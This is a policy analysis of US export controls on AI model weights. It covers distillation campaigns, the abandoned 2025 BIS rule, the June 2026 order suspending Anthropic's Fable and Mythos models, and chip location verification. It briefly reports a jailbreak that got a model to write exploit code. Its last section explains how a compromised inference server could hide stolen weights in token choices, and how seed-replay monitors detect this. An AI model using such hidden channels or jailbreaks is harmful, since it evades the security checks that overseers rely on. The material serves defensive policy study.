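Developers rarely leave a model as it was at the end of its main training run. They fine-tune it for particular jobs, compress it to save memory, and use its answers to train other models. Each practice raises the question of when the result stops being the controlled item. BIS answered it differently for each:

| Change | Treatment under the January 2025 rule | What an investigator would have to show |
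|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a covered model | Still covered; the new training operations added to the total | That the new model came from the covered one |
| Compressing a covered model | Still covered, expressly so for foreign-made models | The same |
| Fine-tuning a published model | Exempt up to a limit on extra operations | How many operations the company had added |
| Training on another unpublished model's answers | The other model's operations added if its answers accounted for more than 10 per cent of training | Where the data came from, and how the other model was trained |

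Fine-tuning would not have taken a covered model off the list, no matter how much further training it involved. Only the foreign direct product rule expressly mentioned compression, but the list entry covered any value learnt in training, so it would probably have applied to a compressed American model too.

A strict definition does not help anyone recognise the model. Changing a single weight changes the file's digital fingerprint. A fine-tuned model usually remains statistically close to its parent, so an expert with both files can often show that one came from the other. But the developer would first have to give investigators, and perhaps the defendant's experts, the original file that the control was meant to keep secret.

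### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The developer only has to ask the teacher questions through its ordinary service and save the replies, so the teacher's weights never leave its owner's servers.

Collecting the answers this way would not have required a licence under the January 2025 control on weights, though other entries on the control list can apply to an answer that contains controlled technology. Just Security reports that the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions, and every model produced information that probably counted as controlled military data in at least one category. But a student can learn a great deal from answers about ordinary programming or mathematics, which no export control covers.

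OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek using its models' output for distillation. Anthropic gave much more detail in February 2026, when it accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

- MiniMax: more than 13 million exchanges
- Moonshot: more than 3.4 million
- DeepSeek: more than 150,000

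The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. Anthropic said it found the pattern by linking the accounts through shared infrastructure and similar requests.

These figures are good evidence that companies attempted distillation on a large scale. They are weaker evidence of how much it helped, because Anthropic could count the requests but not observe the training that followed. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are a small amount of data compared with the trillions of tokens in its main training data, although well-chosen examples can have a large effect late in training.

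Distillation may also become cheaper. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses long sessions. The security company Xint says the flaw let researchers move a model's reasoning traces (the working it produces before it answers) to another model. These traces are valuable for training because they contain the steps as well as the result. Xint demonstrated the flaw but did not show that a Chinese company had exploited it.

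The technical note with the 10 per cent test for generated data would also have applied to distillation. Even a small student model could have exceeded the threshold if its closed teacher model did. Dividing the work among several versions of one teacher would not have avoided this, because the note treated them as a single model. A company that used several different closed teachers for more than 10 per cent of the training would have had to count the training operations of the largest.

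The 10 per cent test would probably have missed the campaigns that Anthropic described. Even if all 16 million exchanges had gone to one company and averaged a generous 10,000 tokens, they would have totalled 160 billion tokens. That is about 1 per cent of the data DeepSeek used to train V3, so a company training a similar model would have had to train on the answers about ten times to reach 10 per cent. The note was better suited to a developer that generated much of its training data with one of its own models.

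The rule also had two exemptions that a distiller could have used. First, it counted the teacher's operations only for unpublished data, so a company could have left them out of its total by posting its collection of answers online. Second, it did not cover the student's weights once a company had published them. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have all published the weights of leading models.

A company that suspects distillation can close accounts, limit how quickly customers make requests and sue anyone it can find. It is more likely to notice millions of requests on its own servers than a single copied file. But the companies Anthropic accused are in China, where an American court order over a breach of a website's terms of use has little force.

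### A file that anyone can download

Because published weights were exempt, a developer that BIS had refused permission to send its model to a bank in Mumbai could have posted the model on the internet, where the bank or the Chinese military could have downloaded it. AGORA's copy of the rule includes a separate statement that none of the rule's security conditions for data centres would prevent "intentional publication". A company that sells access to its best model has a strong commercial reason not to give it away, and BIS was in effect relying on that.

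It is less clear whether a stolen model legally counts as published if the thief posts it online. By then the answer would make little practical difference, because anyone could download the file.

Developers outside the United States can also publish strong models. In late 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones on some measures. By October 2025, it estimated that the average delay was about three months. As of December 2026, the best open models are Chinese and are still some months behind the best closed ones. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of open models is narrowing the capability gap with the United States.

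If foreign users can download a model of similar ability four months after a new closed model is released, a perfectly enforced control on the closed model keeps that ability from them for only about that long. A few months could still be valuable if software companies used them to fix security flaws that the new model had found, but they would be less useful to a government hoping to keep a lasting military advantage.

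The 2025 rule compared models by the number of operations used to train them, not by ability, so a strong open model would not always have exempted weaker closed ones. A published model trained with as few operations as DeepSeek's V3, about one-thirtieth of the threshold, would not have raised the threshold, even if it had outperformed a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The closed model's developer would still have needed a licence to send it to a foreign company, which could have downloaded the better model for free.

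Benchmark scores may make the delay look shorter than it is, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests and the leading American companies have stronger, unreleased models. The delay is also an average across many tasks, so an open model could match the best closed one at school mathematics but remain far behind at finding software flaws, the kind of ability the control was meant to protect.

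### The six-month test

One provision of the rule tried to turn the size of the file into an obstacle. It applied to validated end users and to companies that received covered weights abroad under the licence exception. Three conditions dealt with the weights themselves:

1. The company had to store them on dedicated devices that no other organisation used.
2. For every interface through which someone could reach the weights, directly or indirectly, the company had to work out how much data needed to leave for the interface to do its job. It then had to monitor the flow and block anything faster.
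3. If the permitted rate was high enough for someone to extract the weights in six months or less, the company could allow access only through a narrow, well-defined programming interface, and had to secure that interface against attempts to extract the model.

For a two-terabyte model, the rate at which the third condition took effect is:

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,768,000 seconds ≈ 127,000 bytes per second

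That is about 127 kilobytes per second, or one-thousandth of the capacity of a one-gigabit connection. A video call can use more.

The idea works well for a maintenance connection that only has to carry short commands and status reports. At ten kilobytes per second, copying the whole model would take more than six years, which would leave plenty of time for someone to notice the theft.

The speed limit does much less to protect a commercial service. If each user receives 50 tokens of text per second, at about four bytes a token, 635 simultaneous users would generate 127 kilobytes per second. Almost any popular service would therefore have needed the stricter treatment. Such a service has enough legitimate traffic to hide a slow theft, so its protection has to come from an interface that can return only answers.

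The test's wording left gaps. It applied to each interface separately, not to their combined flow. It also did not specify whether to measure the original file or a compressed version, although a thief could copy a four-bit version in a quarter of the time. A speed limit cannot stop an employee from walking out with a drive, so the rule had separate conditions on guards and staff vetting.

Companies would have done most of the checking themselves. Each would have decided what output rate its interfaces needed and monitored its own traffic. The annual outside certificate covered general security standards listed in another paragraph, but not the output limits. An American developer that kept its weights in the United States and had no validated status would not have had to follow the provision.

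BIS gave companies until 15 January 2026 to comply with these conditions, eight months later than the deadline for most of the rule. It abandoned the rule before either deadline, so there is no evidence of how well the limits would have worked. Six months may have seemed long enough for a stolen model to lose much of its value. Open models were only months behind, so a thief who needed six months might end up with a model no better than those available for free.

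### How well do developers guard their weights?

The best-known scale for measuring the security of model weights comes from a 2024 study by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND identified 38 ways an attacker might obtain weights and proposed five levels of security. The first level should stop amateurs, the second professionals making opportunistic attacks, the third organised criminals and insiders, the fourth routine operations by leading intelligence services, and the fifth their highest-priority operations. RAND judged that no company could yet reach the fifth level, and that doing so would probably require government help.

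Developers have since tightened their security. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced a stricter standard for its most capable models, with more than 100 security measures. These included requiring two people to approve certain kinds of access and limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. The abandoned rule would have required similar measures abroad. But Anthropic did not intend the standard to stop sophisticated insiders or employees working under pressure from a foreign state.

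The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had begun to control entry to some areas with fingerprint scans, restrict which staff could discuss sensitive projects, and block unapproved internet connections from its systems. In February 2026, Anthropic set goals to research much stronger security and to keep central records of important development work, which AI systems would search for signs of insider threats. Such records could also help a regulator learn how a developer had trained a model.

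Outsiders have few ways to check these measures. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. They must report a theft of weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to report a serious security breach, including a theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. Under these rules, European officials may learn of a theft at an American company before BIS does.

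### What has leaked so far

The well-known cases involve older or smaller models, or other secrets, not the newest weights of a leading American developer. This is only mildly reassuring, because a careful thief has no reason to reveal a successful theft.

Two of the cases began with people the developer had allowed to have the weights. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating. In January 2024, a model appeared online that closely resembled those of Mistral, a French developer. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an old model. Mistral had watermarked it, which can help trace a leak, but the watermark did not stop anyone from using the model.

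Both cases are evidence against a system based on approved recipients. BIS would have checked where a foreign company was headquartered and how secure its building was, but a single employee of an approved company could still release the file.

Insiders are also hard to catch quickly. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding took more than a thousand files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers, not model weights. He began copying them in May 2022, and Google did not notice until December 2023. The prosecution succeeded partly because Ding was in California, where the FBI could easily reach him.

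OpenAI's experience shows the problem with voluntary reporting. In early 2023, a hacker got into its internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. The New York Times, which revealed the breach more than a year later, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no connection to a foreign government.

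### Why the problem may be smaller than it looks

Very few companies have weights worth controlling, and BIS described the most advanced closed weights as "closely held" by the companies that made them. Inspectors who regularly visited the dozen or so largest developers could read their training records and test their security. This would do much to solve the classification problem. It would help less with detection, because developers also keep copies in the data centres of cloud companies and business partners, and inspectors could not confirm that nobody had made another copy.

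A stolen model also needs chips. Suppose each copy runs on 32 H100s and can answer 500 people at once. To serve a million people at once, a company would need 2,000 copies and 64,000 chips. It would have trouble assembling that many in secret, and the chip controls would make them expensive, so a stolen model would be unlikely to support a large commercial rival immediately. But a single copy might be enough for a cyberattack, and a typical order of 200 or 300 smuggled chips could run several copies.

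Finally, theft is already a serious crime. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, a person who steals a trade secret for a foreign government can go to prison for 15 years. An organisation can be fined up to $10 million or three times the value of the secret, whichever is greater, and that value can include the research costs the organisation avoided. For a model that cost $1 billion to develop, the maximum fine could reach $3 billion. The secret's value is a better basis for punishment than the transaction price, which is zero when a thief takes a file. The act can apply to conduct abroad if the offender is American or took some step in the United States, but prosecutors still have to identify and catch the thief.

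Laws against theft don't stop a developer from choosing to send its own weights to a foreign partner. Only export law applies to that decision, and export law no longer includes 4E091. A developer may still need a licence to send weights to an embargoed country, a company on the Entity List or certain military users. But no standing rule now requires it to seek one for an ordinary commercial buyer, including most companies in China.

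## What happened when the US put an export control on a working model?

The US government has applied an export control to a working AI model only once. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners in defensive cybersecurity. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against helping with hacking and Mythos 5 has fewer.

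Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), also covered deemed exports and so applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Spencer Fane, a law firm that later represented a customer suing over the order, says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

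| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small group of partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions, including their foreign staff |
| 1 July, the day after Lutnick withdrew the order | The public | The approved institutions, with wider access under discussion |

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

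Lutnick wrote of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not set out the evidence. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a "jailbreak", or way round the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit it.

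Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes another American concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models.

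In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It warned that recalling every developer's models over similar findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments." It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

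Anthropic later tested the technique on other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outsiders could repeat the test because many of the models were on public sale. The result is good evidence that this jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have, but it doesn't show what a better jailbreak might have let them do. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 differs from it only in its safeguards.

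Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes speculation that officials had singled the company out. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns.

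### What changed in 18 days

The one technical change Anthropic reported was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones, trained to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier stops that technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. That figure doesn't apply to other jailbreaks. Anthropic also says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", which makes it harder to tell how much the new classifier mattered to the decision.

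The other changes were promises. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's withdrawal letter lists commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity to it. Anthropic separately promised officials earlier access to some new models and computing power to test them.

When Lutnick relaxed the controls, he first allowed access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but only for organisations the government had approved. He did not allow access to Fable 5 until the government was satisfied with the arrangements for a model that anyone could use.

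On 30 June Lutnick announced that neither model needed a licence any more, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic said the same day that it was still working with the government on giving Mythos 5 to more partners at home and abroad, so officials kept some influence over who received the model after the licence requirement ended.

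### The two legal grounds

The law firm Mayer Brown identifies the letter's legal grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018** authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Telling a company that it needs a licence is one example the section gives.
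- **Section 744.22(b) of the EAR** lets BIS send an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. BIS can use this section when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

BIS has often sent chip companies is-informed letters about particular Chinese customers, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person, including a programmer in Toronto.

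Each ground supports only part of that. Section 744.22(b) allows officials to act overnight but concerns a short list of countries, while section 4817 is not limited to those countries but has a slower procedure. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the section 4817 procedure. They understood the section to require consultation between departments and public notice before Commerce identifies a technology for control. Kessler testified that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters don't need one. That is an answer under section 744.22(b), but it doesn't settle the question about section 4817.

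The old control-list entry for weights, 4E091, would not have helped, because the rule that created it did not restrict access through a programming interface.

### Is using a model online an export?

Both grounds depend on an export taking place when someone in Toronto types a question and an American server sends back an answer. BIS had considered similar services in three advisory opinions, which are still on its website:

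- **2009:** In the opinion that put rented computing power outside the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) reasoned that a cloud company sends its customer no goods, software or technology. It added that the company need not ask about customers' nationality.
- **2011:** A cloud company's foreign IT staff can maintain its servers without receiving a deemed export of the customers' data on them, according to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*.
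- **2014:** In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS found "no export of software" when a foreign user runs a program on an American server without downloading it.

The 2014 opinion addresses the situation closest to Fable 5's. In the 2009 case, customers ran programs that the cloud company could not see, whereas Anthropic supplies the model and can log the requests. The 2011 opinion doesn't protect Anthropic's own engineers, because some of them work directly with the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that such access is probably a release of technology. The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for a few employees and weakest for the millions of customers.

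For foreign nationals inside the United States, Commerce would have to show a "release" of technology or source code. A customer sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or code. The regulations also exclude object code (the machine-readable form of a program) from deemed exports, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Commerce could reply that customers can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. That argument is somewhat persuasive for a company that runs thousands of accounts to collect millions of answers, but much less so for a programmer who asks Fable 5 to fix a bug.

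Another argument, which Harvard Law Review attributes to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that each answer could itself be the export. An answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to make a controlled item, and the 2014 opinion accepted that using software online may involve an export of technology. But this would justify controls only on those answers, whereas Lutnick's order covered the models as a whole. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) nevertheless called the government's legal authority plausible, though he found the facts murky.

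If giving customers access to a model counts as releasing it, Anthropic could also argue that it had already published Fable 5 by putting it on general sale, and the EAR doesn't cover published software. That argument may not succeed, because people can normally pass published software on freely, and no customer had a copy of Fable 5 to pass on.

A narrower order might have avoided the question of whether access to a model is an export. BIS noted in 2009 that a service outside the EAR's usual scope can need a licence if an American provider knows it will directly assist certain weapons work. Since 2021, similar restrictions have covered support for military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. BIS could have relied on these restrictions instead, but Anthropic would then have had to identify military intelligence customers, who could sign up under false names.

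### The lawsuit ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued the US government on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The company told the court that losing Fable 5 had caused "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its statutory powers and that no export control classification covered access to a model in the cloud.

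The 2018 act exempts export control decisions from much of the law that courts ordinarily use to review agency decisions. A challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that they acted unreasonably. Doubts about whether access counts as an export would have been central to Legion's case.

Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers note in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. The Remote Access Security Act, still pending in early December, would give BIS clearer authority over remote access.

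### Why Anthropic could not sort its users

Under the EAR, a "foreign person" is broadly anyone who isn't a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee, or any company not incorporated in the United States. An internet address can suggest where someone is, and a payment card where they bank, but neither establishes nationality. A company relying on them could mistake a French student in Boston for an American, or an American on holiday in Paris for a French citizen.

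Anthropic could have asked customers for passports, as some financial companies do, but not in 90 minutes. Passport checks would also have covered only its direct customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that models also run inside other companies' tools and receive requests from automated agents. If an American bank builds Fable 5 into its customer service, Anthropic sees requests from the bank's account, and the bank may not know which of its customers are foreign.

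Anthropic could have been fined heavily even for innocent mistakes. The maximum civil fine was about $374,000 per violation, so letting in 1,000 foreign users could have led to fines of up to about $374 million if each user counted as one violation. Shutting out every customer was the safe choice, but it also cut off Americans whom the order did not cover.

The 26 June exemption covered foreign employees of organisations on a list approved by officials. Anthropic could apply it because the company had to recognise only about a hundred corporate accounts, instead of establishing each person's nationality. An approved list suits a specialist tool like Mythos 5 but would be impractical for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

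The exemption also let Anthropic's foreign staff work on Mythos 5 again. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that a ban on foreign nationals shuts most engineers at American labs out of their own models, because up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born. They overstate the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order didn't cover.

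### One company with an off switch

The June order was easy to enforce by the usual tests. Officials could check whether the models were off by trying to use them. Anthropic itself held the logs that could prove a violation. The company was based in San Francisco, valued at more than $900 billion and planning to go public, so it had a lot to lose from a prosecution. It could stop all use of the models on its own service and through the three American cloud companies that offered them.

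Even so, only the total shutdown was easy for officials to verify. If Anthropic had kept serving Americans, checking compliance with the order itself would have required officials to establish each user's nationality.

The order would also have covered sending the weights abroad, but the dispute was about access through Anthropic's service, and there was no known transfer of weights to stop. The order's success is therefore no evidence that BIS could detect or recover a copied file.

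An export control would be harder to apply to fifty American developers with similar models, because officials would have to assess fifty sets of safeguards and negotiate fifty settlements. Anthropic's settlement took 18 days of almost daily talks, so ten teams working at that pace would need 90 days to finish, and some developers would have released new models by then. Officials could not safely leave out any developer, because users would move to whichever capable model was still available. The House members raised this with Lutnick, asking whether other models had the same capability and whether the department had judged them by the same standard.

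However, a letter to one company can also influence others. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners, at the government's request. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system for showing models to officials before release, and stated that it did not create compulsory licensing. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't use the voluntary system. The threat may well have encouraged OpenAI to cooperate, but its model had already been under government review, so the timing doesn't prove it.

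A developer abroad could refuse more easily. If a French company ran a similar model on servers in France, BIS would first have to establish that American law covered the model, then persuade the company to comply without being able to raid it. Cutting off the company's chip supply would not stop a service that was already running.

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can shut it off centrally. Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes model weights, makes Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic found in tests could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5.

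### Did customers abroad turn to other models?

European officials and other American allies were frustrated that decisions in Washington could determine their access to AI, Semafor reported. Some developers saw an opportunity. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe three launches that followed the order:

- The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open model, promoting it as one that businesses anywhere could download and run.
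- Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model, built on Alibaba's Qwen.
- The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three as responses to American policy. The order can explain the advertising and perhaps the timing of the launches, but Z.ai released its model the day after Lutnick's letter, so it must have started developing the model well before then. The advertising also isn't evidence that customers switched.

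Their main usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many models. Chinese open models rose from less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. But most of that period came before the order, when price and quality were already attracting users. OpenRouter's customers can also change models more easily than a bank that has spent a year building one into its systems.

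To isolate the order's effect, researchers would need to compare foreign customers' usage and contracts just before and after 12 June. They would also need to separate customers who moved to Chinese or open models from those who chose OpenAI or Anthropic's older Opus 4.8, which stayed online throughout.

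## Could technical checks replace self-reporting?

Few export controls are as easy to check as Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026. Engineers have proposed using the machines themselves, instead of companies' reports, to determine where a chip is or how much computing power went into a model. The methods for locating chips are the closest to being used. The methods for weights mostly help developers keep their models secret, and do little to stop a developer that wants to send its model abroad.

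### Timing a signal to a chip

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, recommends a method that relies on the speed of light. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and returns it. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took:

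greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second, so in 10 milliseconds it covers 3,000 kilometres. A chip that replies within that time must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* notes that internet signals travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, which would reduce the maximum distance to 1,000 kilometres. The 1,500-kilometre limit is safer because some radio links are faster than fibre.

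An owner can delay a chip's reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. Hainan, in southern China, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Johor in Malaysia, so a reply to a Johor server within 10 milliseconds would prove that the chip wasn't in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. The test is much harder to pass near a border. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply within one millisecond to rule out China, including the time the chip takes to sign it.

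Satellite positioning is more precise but easier to fake. IAPS says faking a GPS signal can cost as little as $200, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that the signals often can't penetrate data-centre walls.

The replica servers in the Super Micro case could not have signed a reply. The real ones, in China, would have replied too slowly or not at all. But a chip may also fail to reply because it is broken or in storage. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a buyer with 2,000 chips would lose about nine a year, so it would have to explain itself if 200 did not reply.

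The method works only when a chip is running and connected to a network, so it can't follow a chip in transit. It also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a server in Johor would pass the check even if a company in Beijing were renting it.

Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that a smuggler with physical access might also tamper with a chip and extract its secret key. A device in Malaysia could then reply on behalf of a chip in China. They propose recognising each chip by its physical characteristics instead, and in small tests they re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips. Attackers could also take over a landmark server, or use private fibre lines to fool a system that estimates distance from typical internet delays.

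### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own tool

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says the bill includes the act and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days.

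The committee's version gave the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement, but did not say that chips must send signals. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location pings as alternatives. If Commerce chose attestations, the act would add another form of self-reporting. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the text called for "periodic" rather than random inspections, which might give owners time to hide evidence. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the Super Micro allegations support this concern.

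The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account.

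Nvidia's products are better evidence. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes Fleet Intelligence, a tool announced in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in. Tang and Tran say the location feature appears to work only on Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is newer than the H100 and H200. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of the timing method on H100s, so older chips could probably use that method too. Nvidia first offered its software as an option, which a smuggler would decline, so its November 2026 decision to make a location tool compulsory for some foreign data centres matters more for enforcement.

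### Inspectors, cameras and returned chips

Avellar and Grunewald also review checks that need people. They rate on-site inspection as highly effective, although their ratings are judgements, not test results. One defendant in the Super Micro indictment allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm, so inspectors should confirm who is showing them round. They should also request signed replies from a sample of chips, which a relabelled replica couldn't produce.

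Video inspections are cheaper but easier to stage, especially now that AI can generate live video. An auditor can make faking one harder by giving staff unexpected instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code.

BIS could also ask an owner to send particular chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. If the owner has diverted a share f of its chips and BIS picks n at random:

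chance of picking at least one diverted chip = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 10 per cent of an owner's chips are missing and BIS requests 22 at random, it has a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip. The number of requests needed is about the same whether the owner has 1,000 chips or 100,000. BIS would first need a register of serial numbers and owners, which it does not have. Some newer systems also mount several chips on one board, so requesting one chip could put others out of use.

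Independent auditors could do much of this work. The January 2025 rule would have used accredited assessors to certify data-centre security, but nobody yet accredits auditors to verify export compliance. Auditors would also need to look beyond the sites that companies declare. Avellar and Grunewald recall that in the late 1980s, international nuclear inspectors concentrated on individual facilities in Iraq and missed the country's secret weapons programme.

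### Checking a server's answers for hidden data

A hacker who controls a server running a model could hide the model's weights in its answers. The server normally uses random numbers to choose each token from the likely candidates. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the hacker can make one stand for 0 and the other for 1, then have the server choose the one that matches the next bit of the weights. The answers would still look like ordinary text, but an accomplice could decode the weights from them.

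*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording the seed, the starting value for the random numbers a model uses to choose tokens. A trusted server then repeats a random sample of requests with the same model and seed, and should choose the same tokens. Tiny rounding differences between runs leave the choice uncertain at about 2 per cent of tokens, so to avoid detection a hacker has to hide the stolen weights in those tokens.

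On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion weights, the method limited hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent of what the traffic could carry. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper gives the false-positive rate as below 0.01 in its abstract but as 0.01 per cent in the body, a hundredfold difference in how many false alarms would need investigating.

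The checks take much less computing power than running the service again. The trusted server can process a finished answer all at once, which is several times more efficient than generating it token by token. It also needs to check only a small sample. A service that sends out a terabyte of text a day, at two kilobytes an answer, produces 500 million answers. If 1 per cent contain hidden data, checking 100,000 answers, or 0.02 per cent, would find about 1,000 of them.

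Deciding when to raise the alarm is harder. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the 2025 method with an alarm set to go off at the first token the method classed as dangerous. The alarm went off for almost every sequence of honest answers, and never for a hacker who did not know the seed. The 2025 paper gave no rule for combining evidence from many tokens, so this is a fair test of only one way to use the method.

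Their own method keeps a running score, which starts at 1. In simplified form, each answer changes it as follows:

new score = old score × [1 + λ × (A − q)]

A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly each answer affects the score. If q is 0.1 and λ is 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and a clean one halves it. If half the answers are suspicious, the score passes the alarm level of 200 after about 11 answers. If only a tenth are suspicious, the score shrinks towards zero.

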